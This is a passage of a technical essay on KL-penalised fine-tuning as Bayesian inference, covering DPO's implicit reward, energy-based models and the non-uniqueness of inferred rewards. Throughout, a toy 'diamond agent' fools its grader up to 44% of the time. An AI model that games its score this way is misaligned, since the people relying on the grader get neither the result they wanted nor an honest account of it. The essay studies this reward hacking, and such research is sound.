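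"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RL is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. RL without the KL penalty leads to collapse, but generative distributional control, which minimizes a different divergence from a target and isn't equivalent to RL, gets results comparable to RL with the penalty. The paper concludes that the penalized method works because it minimizes a divergence, and that calling it RL is "just a redescription". To describe the method as RL, one can add β log(p(x)/q(x)) to the reward, where p is the prior and q is the policy, but then the reward depends on the policy that is supposed to maximize it.

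The conclusion seems too strong, because the target distribution contains the reward. Without the reward, minimizing the divergence would return the original model. The argument does show that one should look at the target when asking what training will produce.

Korbak and colleagues are right that a KL penalty changes the optimum, but β must be fairly large to preserve much of the original distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues take two outputs that are equally likely under the original model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A model trained perfectly on this objective would lose nearly all its variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse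 to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is older than its use with language models. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) studies an agent that influences how the world moves from one state to the next. The prior is the "passive dynamics", meaning how the world would move if the agent did nothing, and the agent is penalized by the KL divergence between the controlled and the passive dynamics. Planning over many steps normally requires solving equations in which each state's value depends on the best of several choices. The paper shows that with this penalty, the exponentiated values satisfy linear equations, which are much easier to solve.

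*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) applies the same mathematics to the brain, with a default policy as the prior.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum entropy, which also weights each choice by its exponentiated reward. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and rewarding a policy for its entropy is the same as penalizing its KL divergence from a uniform prior. Maximum-entropy RL is therefore the special case in which the generator has no bias. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the diamond agent would fool the score 99.6% of the time, compared with 44% under the biased prior.

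*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought this work together in a framework called control as inference. The agent assumes that it will act optimally and infers from this which actions it will take. Levine showed that maximum-entropy RL is equivalent to exact inference when the outcomes of actions are deterministic, but only to variational inference when they are stochastic.

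The difference matters for an agent that acts in the world. Suppose one mine always yields two diamonds, while another yields four or none with equal probability, and the prior favours neither. An agent that scores each mine by its expected yield is indifferent between them. An agent that conditions exactly on success exponentiates each possible yield before averaging, and at β = 1 it prefers the gamble by nearly four to one. It reasons as if success were guaranteed, and four diamonds would best explain success. Variational inference avoids this mistake by changing only the agent's policy and keeping each mine's odds fixed.

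In 2015, the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the same form from a model of rational inattention, in which information about a person's options is costly. The best strategy chooses each option with a probability proportional to its average probability of being chosen times exp(payoff/λ), where λ is the unit cost of information. The average probabilities serve as the prior, but they are part of the optimal strategy, whereas the prior in the diamond example is fixed in advance.

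### What the equality requires

The derivation allows q to be any distribution over plans and assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum. It also assumes that Z is finite, which is always true with four plans and is true with infinitely many plans if the score has an upper limit.

The prior has to give some probability to every plan that might be chosen. If p(x) is zero, the product is zero however high the score. A policy that gave such a plan any probability would diverge infinitely from the prior, so no score could justify it. Language models usually meet this condition because they ordinarily give every possible text at least a tiny probability. It is less clear that people meet it. If value-child could not have thought of the blackboard scribbles, no finite β would make him draw them, but if the idea was only very improbable, a high enough score could.

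β has to stay fixed too, since each β has its own optimum. The number also means little by itself. Dymetman calculates the β for which the optimal policy would answer correctly 90% of the time. It is about 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. A model that is already right 90% of the time needs no change, so β is infinite.

Finally, the exponential depends on the choice of divergence. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that other measures of distance from the prior lead to other families of distributions, some of which use a power of the score instead of its exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues show that even reversing the arguments of the KL divergence, so that the penalty is KL(p‖q) instead of KL(q‖p), changes the policy to βp(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is the number above the highest score that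 makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 2, that policy would exploit the score 71% of the time, compared with 3% for the tilted distribution. The reversed penalty is an average over the prior, so it barely increases when the policy raises the probability of a plan that is very unlikely under the prior.

### How far practice departs from the formula

Tan and Hong (2025) correctly point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the formula follows from the objective and not from any particular training algorithm. But they then analyse fine-tuned models as if training had reached the optimum, and recent work gives several reasons to doubt that it does.

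The first is that some popular algorithms optimize a different objective. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, samples several answers to a question and scores each one relative to the others. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derived the policies GRPO settles on, ignoring its limit on the size of each update. Those policies are not the prior times the exponentiated reward, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group and its penalty acts like the reversed KL divergence near those policies, perhaps unintentionally. Changing the penalty to KL(q‖p) and not dividing by the spread would restore the formula.

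Even engineers who intend to use the right penalty can apply it wrongly, because they have to estimate the divergence from samples, and an estimate can be right on average while pushing the model in the wrong direction. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Vedant Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways to include such an estimate in training and found that only one gives the correct push on average. Another gives an average push of zero, so the penalty only adds noise. When they trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, some incorrect versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The correct version led to better results, including on science questions outside the training material.

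Limits on what a model can represent cause a separate problem. Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a string is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it can't represent the ideal distribution over the nine correct strings. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the ideal policy would give nearly half its probability to the other six correct strings. At β = 0.1, the best policy found put 97% on 000 alone. A policy without this restriction also collapsed at small β when training started from the original model, so training can miss the optimum even when the model can represent it.

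Researchers have seen something similar to this toy example in real training. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions while a language model learned to reason. Raising β sharply reduced KL(q‖p), which the penalty targets, but KL(p‖q) fell much more slowly. The trained model mostly produced outputs the original might have produced, but it had dropped many of the original's ways of solving problems.

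Some engineers leave out the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Dymetman cites researchers who dropped it in 2025 because they considered it unnecessarily cautious for long chains of reasoning. Without a penalty, the objective no longer favours the tilted distribution, and the result depends on how and for how long the model is trained. One can still treat the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the original's as a score, even if no such score was used in training.

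## Reading a score back out of a policy

Anyone who knows the prior, the policy and β can run the formula backwards. Dividing the tilted distribution by the prior leaves exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β then gives

```
r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p(x) ) + β log Z
```

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for plans that the policy makes more likely than the prior did, and negative for plans it makes less likely. The second term is the same for every plan. The implicit rewards for the four diamond plans at β = 1 are as follows.

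| Plan | Prior | Policy | Implicit reward | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 0.5 | 0.201 | −0.910 | 1 |
| Synthesize | 0.3 | 0.328 | 0.090 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0.199 | 0.029 | −1.910 | 0 |
| Fool the score | 0.001 | 0.441 | 6.090 | 8 |

Each implicit reward is the original score minus log Z, which is 1.910 here. Someone who sees only the two columns of probabilities can't work out this shift, because Z depends on the scores they are trying to recover. They don't need it to predict the agent's choices, because a shift common to all the scores cancels out of the policy. The shift also leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so fooling the score beats synthesizing by 6 points on either scale.

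The shift does matter when someone reads a single implicit reward as a measure of how good a plan is. Mining produces a diamond, yet its implicit reward is −0.910. It is negative because synthesizing and fooling the score both have higher rewards, and they take up so much of the probability that mining becomes less likely than it was under the prior.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The inversion became important in practice because it let engineers do without a separate grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a network called a reward model to predict their choices. They then use RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method usually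 called DPO.

It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into preferences. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

```
P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ] = σ( r(A) − r(B) )
```

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A judge who follows the diamond scores would prefer synthesizing to mining 73% of the time. The implicit rewards give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores.

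A language model has a different Z for each prompt, and nobody can calculate it in practice. However, the two answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. If we replace each score with its implicit reward plus β log Z, the two copies of β log Z cancel:

```
P(A over B) = σ( β log( q(A)/p(A) ) − β log( q(B)/p(B) ) )
```

Here q is the model in training and p is the reference model. Everything on the right comes from the probabilities that two models give to two answers. DPO adjusts q to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with w as the answer the judge chose and l as the one the judge rejected, it minimizes the loss

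```
−log σ( β log( q(w)/p(w) ) − β log( q(l)/p(l) ) )
```

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this push depends on how wrong the implicit rewards were about the comparison. Suppose the diamond agent has already reached the tilted distribution. The push towards synthesizing has a weight of 0.27 when the judge prefers synthesizing, and the push towards mining has a weight of 0.73 when the judge prefers mining. Since the judge prefers synthesizing 73% of the time, the pushes cancel on average and the policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues found that these weights matter, since a model trained by a simpler method without them wrote summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

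GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The figure was 57% for PPO, a standard RL algorithm that used a separate reward model. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The trained models had at most 6 billion parameters, but at that scale, leaving out the separate reward model did not make the summaries worse.

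### What "secretly a reward model" means

Rafailov and colleagues proved that if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability, every reward function is equivalent to exactly one of the form β log(q/p). They treat two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so requiring this form doesn't restrict the preferences or optimal policies that DPO can represent.

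To find it, we subtract β log Z from any member of the set. Only one member works, because adding any nonzero constant to it would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add up to one. For example, multiplying the prior by the exponentials of the original diamond scores gives values that add up to 6.756 instead of one. The theorem covers preferences that follow Bradley–Terry or its extension to rankings of several answers. It doesn't cover a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since no score could represent those preferences.

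The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Literally, this means that once we fix a reference model and β, a language model determines a score for every answer, up to a constant for each prompt, and is itself the best possible policy for that score. This is true of any language model, even one with random weights, because we define the score to make it true. DPO training makes the score substantive by fitting it to human preferences.

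The theorem doesn't imply that the chatbot calculates the score while it writes. Calculating the score requires the reference model, which the chatbot doesn't need in order to write. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the score will be accurate for answers unlike those in the training data.

The missing constant helps to explain why models often become less likely during DPO training to write even the answers that judges preferred, which had puzzled engineers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *From r to Q* that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own outputs equals −β KL(p‖q), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the diamond example it is −0.80. Engineers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers are typical of its output and their average implicit reward has to fall. DPO can still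 work as long as the implicit reward of the rejected answers falls further.

### From whole answers to single words

DPO treats a complete answer as one choice, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a number, called a logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the tilted distribution again, except that the best next token depends on what can come after it.

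Suppose the diamond agent builds its plan in two steps. It first decides whether to make diamonds or stay in the office, and this step receives no score of its own. If it makes diamonds, it either mines or synthesizes them. If it stays in the office, it either does nothing or fools the judges. To match the original prior, it must start out making diamonds with probability 0.8 and staying in the office with probability 0.2. Once in the office, it would fool the judges with probability 1/200.

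To choose well at the first step, the agent needs to know how much each position is worth. Its soft value is

```
V(s) = β log Σ p(a|s) exp( r(a)/β )
```

where the sum runs over the choices a that remain in position s. This is β log Z for the rest of the plan. At β = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| First step | Prior | Soft value V | Prior × exp(V) | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 0.8 | 1.50 | 3.58 | 0.53 |
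| Stay in the office | 0.2 | 2.77 | 3.18 | 0.47 |

The products add up to 6.756, the same Z as before. The agent now stays in the office 47% of the time, and when it stays, it fools the judges 94% of the time. It therefore still carries out the fooling plan 44% of the time.

The grader's error about the last step raises the value of the step before it, staying in the office. Staying earns nothing itself, and an agent that then followed its prior would average a score of only 0.04. The soft value of staying is still high, because an agent that then acts optimally can expect a score of 7.50, less a penalty of 4.73 for departing from its prior.

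The logit for each first step combines this value with the logarithm of the prior, and is 1.27 for making diamonds and 1.16 for staying in the office. Someone who saw only these two numbers could not tell that the agent makes diamonds largely out of habit and stays in the office largely because of what it can do there.

In RL, a Q-value is the expected total reward from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards. A soft Q-value also counts the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that every language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. The reward for a step is its logit minus the soft value of the next position. For staying in the office, this is 1.16 − 2.77 = −1.61, which is the logarithm of 0.2, so the step has no reward beyond what the prior contributes.

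They noted that a reward recovered this way may not be smooth or well-behaved. One reason is that adding the same number to all the logits at one step doesn't change any probabilities. If we add 5 to both logits for the choice in the office, the recovered reward for staying there falls by 5 and the reward for each choice that follows rises by 5, so the total for each complete plan stays the same.

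Even so, per-token rewards can be informative. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards from a model trained with DPO changed mainly at the altered words, although the training had compared only whole summaries. This single example doesn't show how often the method works.

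Their other experiment used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once. If a model's logits already contain future reward, searching for probable text amounts to searching for a high score. Keeping five candidates raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers interpreted as over-optimization of the learned reward. So an implicit score can become unreliable under heavy search, much as an explicit grader's score can.

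### One distribution, two kinds of model

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact relation between models that score whole answers and models that predict one token at a time. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a score, exponentiates it and divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all possible answers. Low energy corresponds to a high score, as in physics. The tilted distribution is an energy-based model whose score, at β = 1, is the reward plus the logarithm of the prior. An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, instead rescales its probabilities to sum to one at every token.

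The conversion between them takes one line in each direction:

```
logit(step)  = reward(step) + V(next position)
reward(step) = logit(step)  − V(next position)
```

At the last token there is no next position, so the logit equals the reward. If only complete answers have scores, we can assign the whole score to the last token. Blondel and colleagues proved that the conversion is one-to-one and that both models give every answer the same probability. They derived the conversion from the chain rule, by which the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

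Reading rewards out of a policy's logits takes far less computation than calculating the logits from the rewards. For one 100-token answer and a vocabulary of 50,000, reading out the rewards takes about 5 million terms. Calculating the logits takes about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms, because the value of the first token depends on every possible continuation. This is why engineers have to train a model to turn a score into a policy.

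Learning from examples avoids the compute-intensive calculation. Blondel and colleagues showed that a model trained to predict the next token and an energy-based model trained on whole answers have the same best solution, and confirmed this with toy models small enough to calculate Z exactly. In response to critics who say next-token training makes models bad at planning ahead, they argue that a perfectly trained model's logits would account for every continuation, so a failure to plan must come from imperfect training.

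That reply is correct about perfect models, but in the theorem, the logits are a table with a separate entry for every possible text. A real network has to estimate those entries from the text so far. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it a "dual task", since each logit must include both the immediate reward and the value of everything that might follow.

In the diamond example, the value of staying in the office comes almost entirely from a continuation with a prior probability of 1 in 200. A network that didn't account for this continuation would stay in the office about 5% of the time instead of 47%. The conversion shows what an ideal generator's logits would contain, but a trained network may never have computed it.

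### A reward in ordinary language models

A model trained with DPO has learned from human judgments, so it may not be surprising that we can get a score out of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Generalist Reward Models* and argued that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call endogenous.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of behavior and looks for a reward that would explain them. The version they use looks for the reward that makes the examples score as well as possible compared with the best that any policy could achieve, where policies also get credit for variety. The best achievable total is V(prompt), the soft value at the start. (There is no reference model here, so V is β times the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, each first divided by β.) If we write each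 step's reward as its logit minus the value of the next position, most of the values cancel:

```
Σ [ logit − V(next position) ] − V(prompt)
    = Σ [ logit − V(current position) ]
    = β Σ log q(token)
```

The last line is β times the log-probability of the example text, which ordinary next-token training maximizes. So the logits that best predict the text also solve the inverse problem, and one can read the reward from them without further training.

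*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) rewrites an inverse reinforcement learning method as next-token training with an extra term that links successive steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning on example answers is equivalent to inverse soft Q-learning, and uses the resulting token-level rewards for further reinforcement learning.

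The endogenous reward summed over a whole answer equals β times the answer's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. An answer therefore scores highly if the model predicts that people would be likely to write it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the assumption under which this score measures quality, which is that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts.

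Much of the internet doesn't meet that standard. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper mentions a misconception that half of people believe. A model that predicts such a population well would score the misconception about as highly as the truth. Li and colleagues themselves warn that RL on an endogenous reward could amplify the original model's biases. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that choosing the smallest reward that fits the data can remove the ambiguity in the recovered reward. This picks out a single function, but it doesn't show that the writers of the text cared about it.

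The results are nonetheless better than one might expect. On RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method of prompting Qwen to act as a judge scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but was not far above guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%).

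The score also depended on the instructions in the prompt. On academic examples, it agreed with the preferred answer 76.9% of the time with a prompt for academic writing, compared with 30.4% with a prompt for entertainment.

Li and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train the same model with RL. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They had proved that the gap between a model trained this way and the expert grows at most linearly with the length of the answer, while the upper bound for the original model grows quadratically. Both are worst-case bounds, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement. They also showed that repeating the procedure brings no further improvement, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward it learned from.

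These experiments support the theory less directly than they seem to. The model in the RM-Bench test had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so its judgment may not come from predicting ordinary text. The researchers also gave later tokens less weight in the score. In the RM-Bench test, each token counted 7% less than the one before it, until the weight reached a minimum of 0.03 after about fifty tokens. With unequal weights, the values of the intermediate positions no longer cancel, so the score is no longer the log-probability of the answer. It depends partly on the overall level of the logits at each step, which next-token training does not determine.

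### The claim at full strength

These results give serious reason to think that a biased generator already is an evaluator. Before any grader has affected it, the diamond agent's generator can be compared with a neutral one that gives each plan a probability of 0.25. At β = 1, the diamond agent's implicit rewards are then 0.69 for mining, 0.18 for synthesizing, −0.23 for doing nothing and −5.52 for fooling the score. An agent with the neutral generator and a grader that assigned these scores would, if it made the optimal trade-off, choose every plan exactly as often as the original, so an observer could not distinguish the two agents by their choices in this situation.

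A generator can implicitly evaluate whole plans even if it builds them piece by piece, without a separate step to check the finished plan. In an ideal generator, the probability of the first step already reflects the value of everything that could follow. Implicit evaluation also doesn't require anyone to set out to train a grader, since next-token training solves the same problem as a search for the reward behind the text. With DPO, engineers fit a generator to human judgments using the same preference model they would have used to train a separate grader.

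On this view, value-child does grade the blackboard scribbles, and Turner's two designs are two descriptions of the same agent. But inverting the policy gives only one number for each plan in one situation. To settle the dispute about safety, the recovered score would have to still describe the agent in new situations, under longer search and after more training.

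## Why the split into prior and score is not unique

We had to know the diamond agent's prior to recover its scores from its policy. Someone who sees only the policy can assume any prior that gives every plan some probability, and the formula will return scores that reproduce the policy exactly. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine the prior or the scores.

### One policy, many priors

Each row below assumes a different prior and gives the implicit rewards that turn it into the agent's policy at β = 1.

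| Assumed prior | Mine | Synthesize | Do nothing | Fool the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.199, 0.001 (the original) | −0.910 | 0.090 | −1.910 | 6.090 |
| 0.25 for each plan | −0.217 | 0.272 | −2.139 | 0.568 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.699 | −0.604 | −2.318 | 6.090 |
| 0.201, 0.328, 0.029, 0.441 (the policy itself) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A uniform prior shrinks the fooling plan's lead over synthesizing from 6 points to 0.3. With the prior that favors synthesizing, the agent thinks of synthesizing 60% of the time but does it only 33% of the time. The formula therefore gives synthesizing a negative score, as if the agent disliked it, and mining now outranks it. If the prior is the policy itself, every score is zero, which describes an agent that has no preferences and acts on whatever comes to mind.

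We can also start from the scores and work out the prior. Suppose the agent rates every plan by its true worth, which is 1 for mining, 2 for synthesizing, and 0 for both doing nothing and fooling the score. Multiplying the policy by exp(−worth) and rescaling gives the prior that produces the same policy: 0.126 for mining, 0.075 for synthesizing, 0.050 for doing nothing and 0.749 for fooling the score. So an agent that fools the score 44% of the time could have a decent generator and a badly flawed grader, or a flawless grader and a generator that proposes fooling the score about 75% of the time. Repairing the grader would help only in the first case.

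Counting the unknowns shows how much freedom there is. Four probabilities that add up to one contain three independent numbers. The prior contains another three, the gaps between scores three more, and β is one more, so three known numbers would have to fix seven unknown ones. (Doubling β and all the scores together changes nothing, for example.)

Every policy that gives each plan a nonzero probability is therefore the best policy for some score. Even a generator with randomly chosen probabilities encodes a score in this sense, so saying only that a generator encodes a score doesn't distinguish it from any other generator.

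Even a uniform prior, which favors no plan, depends on how we count plans. Measured against a uniform prior, the agent's original generator seemed to grade mining 6.2 points above fooling the score. Suppose there are ten judges, and we count confusing each of them as a separate plan with probability 0.0001. Against a uniform prior over the resulting thirteen plans, the gap between mining and confusing any one judge is 8.5 points, although the agent hasn't changed. How low value-child implicitly graded the blackboard scribbles also depends on how finely we divide up what he might have done.

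### What behavior reveals about rewards

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known about this kind of problem from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) noted that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. If every action earns the same reward, for instance, every policy is optimal. As a heuristic, they suggested choosing the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from others.

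A KL penalty removes some of this ambiguity. If we know β and the prior, and the agent makes a single choice, the scores are fixed up to a constant, and a constant score fits only an agent that follows its prior. But this isn't enough when the agent makes a series of choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied maximum-entropy agents, whose prior over actions is uniform. They proved that if a policy q gives every action some probability, one can choose any function v that assigns a number to each state of the world, and exactly one reward function will make q optimal with v as its soft value:

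```
r(s, a) = β log q(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(next state) ]
```

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the states that action a could lead to. With n states, we can still choose n numbers freely. We used this freedom earlier when we added 5 to both logits in the office, which moved 5 points of reward from one step to the next. We can't tell from watching the agent how much it values an action for its own sake and how much for where the action leads.

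Cao and colleagues also showed how to remove the ambiguity. Suppose two agents discount the future differently, or act in environments where actions have different effects. If the two settings differ enough, the agents' policies together either determine a shared reward function up to a constant or show that no single reward function fits both. Cao and colleagues wanted the actual reward, not just one that fits, because only the actual reward allows valid predictions of what an agent will do when its environment changes. They warned that if the settings are too similar, errors in estimating the policies can make the result unreliable.

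Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how ambiguous the reward remains under different kinds of evidence. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best in each state. An agent with exponential choice probabilities reveals more, because how often it picks a worse action shows how much worse that action is. Even then, moving reward between steps, as above, or between the possible outcomes of a single action can leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

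Suppose a mine yields four diamonds or none, with equal probability. An agent that scores these outcomes 4 and 0 gives the mine an average score of 2. An agent that hates diamonds and scores the same outcomes −6 and 10 also gives it an average of 2. The two agents make the same choices as long as the odds stay even. If a new seam raises the chance of four diamonds to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and −4.4, and the agents no longer make the same choices.

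Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that perfectly fit the old behavior can give that action any average reward under the new probabilities. This holds only if rewards can depend on the action's outcome, not just on the state and the action.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use, as Skalse and colleagues emphasize. Any row of the table will do if we only want to reproduce the diamond agent's choices in the situation where we observed them. But Turner and Shah disagree about what agents would do in new situations and under longer search, where different rows can lead to different choices.

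### Planners and rewards

These theorems assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the same policy every time. An AI that picked a compatible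 reward and maximized it on the person's behalf might therefore do terribly. Whatever it does, under some reward function it would fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

One might hope that simplicity would help, as it does elsewhere in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. They consider three degenerate explanations of a policy:

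- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that contains the correct planner and reward can run them to get the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of these degenerate explanations. So in any reasonable programming language, they are almost as short as the shortest explanation. Simplicity can't settle the sign of the reward either, because a person who competently pursues a reward behaves exactly like one who has the negative of that reward and competently works against it, and the second description needs only two extra minus signs.

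Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these. To describe human biases, it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They argue for this informally and don't prove it. They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals and mistakes must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

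The degenerate explanations closely resemble splits of the diamond agent's policy. Using the policy as its own prior gives a score of zero everywhere, so the generator alone determines what the agent does. Using a uniform prior gives a score that only encodes how often the agent does each thing. We can even negate the original scores, so that fooling scores −8, if we assume a generator that proposes fooling 99.8% of the time. This generator looks absurd, but one line of code can define it as the original prior multiplied by exp(2 × original score).

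The proof shows that comparing the lengths of complete explanations fails to identify the agent's real planner and reward, but it doesn't show that the agent has neither. The shortest program for a degenerate explanation may well run the real planner on the real reward and then discard the labels. Someone who could look inside the program might still see which computation produced the behavior.

### Does every behavior maximize something?

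In 2018, Shah made a similar argument about utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Any system acts as if it maximized some utility function, because we can assign 1 to whatever action the system would take after a given history of observations and actions, and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes the function constructed this way from its behavior. Shah was responding to the argument that a highly intelligent AI would have to act as if it maximized expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way.

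*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning but says that it overlooks a connection between coherent choice and goals. Grace (2021), who goes on to dispute the argument, infers from it that a concept of goal-directedness that fits any behavior can't by itself imply that an AI is dangerous, since not all behavior threatens humanity.

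The same reasoning applies to the claim that a biased generator is already a grader. If this means only that some prior and some score reproduce the generator's probabilities, it is true of every generator, including harmless ones. So it isn't evidence that a biased generator carries the risks of an agent that searches for high scores. This weakens the case for treating Turner's two designs as one.

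The non-uniqueness of the split doesn't refute what Shah said about Turner's planning loop, since that program contains an actual grader. Shah would need a further argument to make the same claim about a generator that never rates anything.

The prior-and-score formula is also less empty than Shah's construction in one respect. Once we fix the prior and β, the scores for a single choice are determined up to a constant, and the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. In later discussion, Shah agreed that describing a system as a utility maximizer isn't vacuous if we also know how it would behave in other circumstances. The same should hold for describing a system with a prior and scores.

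### Value inside or outside the world model

Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have a related disagreement about where an agent's goals belong in a probabilistic model of action. Active inference, which began as a theory of the brain, treats perception and action as parts of one inference process. The alternative is control as inference, the framework that Levine brought together. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) write both in the same notation and find that the main difference is where value enters each model.

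Control as inference and active inference both begin with a generative model, which gives the agent's joint probabilities for actions, hidden states of the world and observations. With this model alone, the agent can infer what is happening but not what to do. Control as inference keeps the model accurate and represents goals with a separate optimality variable, as in the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning. Active inference adds no variable and instead changes the model to predict the observations the agent prefers.

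Suppose the diamond agent considers doing nothing. Under control as inference, it correctly predicts that it will see no diamonds, then infers that doing nothing is unlikely to be optimal. Under active inference, it starts out expecting to see diamonds, and rejects doing nothing because that would make the expectation false.

In both approaches, the best distribution over plans is a prior over plans multiplied by an exponential and rescaled, and the exponent includes how well the predicted results match the agent's goals. The remaining terms differ. The active-inference agent gives a plan extra credit for what it would reveal about the hidden state of the world, so it values a geological survey even apart from the diamonds the survey might lead to. The control-as-inference agent gives no such credit. It explores only by keeping its actions varied, and it favors states that its observations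 identify clearly.

Millidge and colleagues also construct a version of active inference that puts the bias in a different part of the model, the probability of an observation given the state. With the right choice of bias, its objective is exactly that of control as inference in a world the agent can fully observe. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control under partial observation, while *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies active inference as a form of control as inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) treats active inference as control as inference with a different objective, and vice versa.

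One can often move value from one part of a model to another, but the behavior stays the same only if the other terms in the objective are adjusted to match. The move can also destroy information. Active inference represents goals as predictions about observations, so it keeps no separate record of which observations are likely. If such an agent wanted diamonds, its estimate of how many a mine would yield would mix a forecast with a preference.

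### When a split means something

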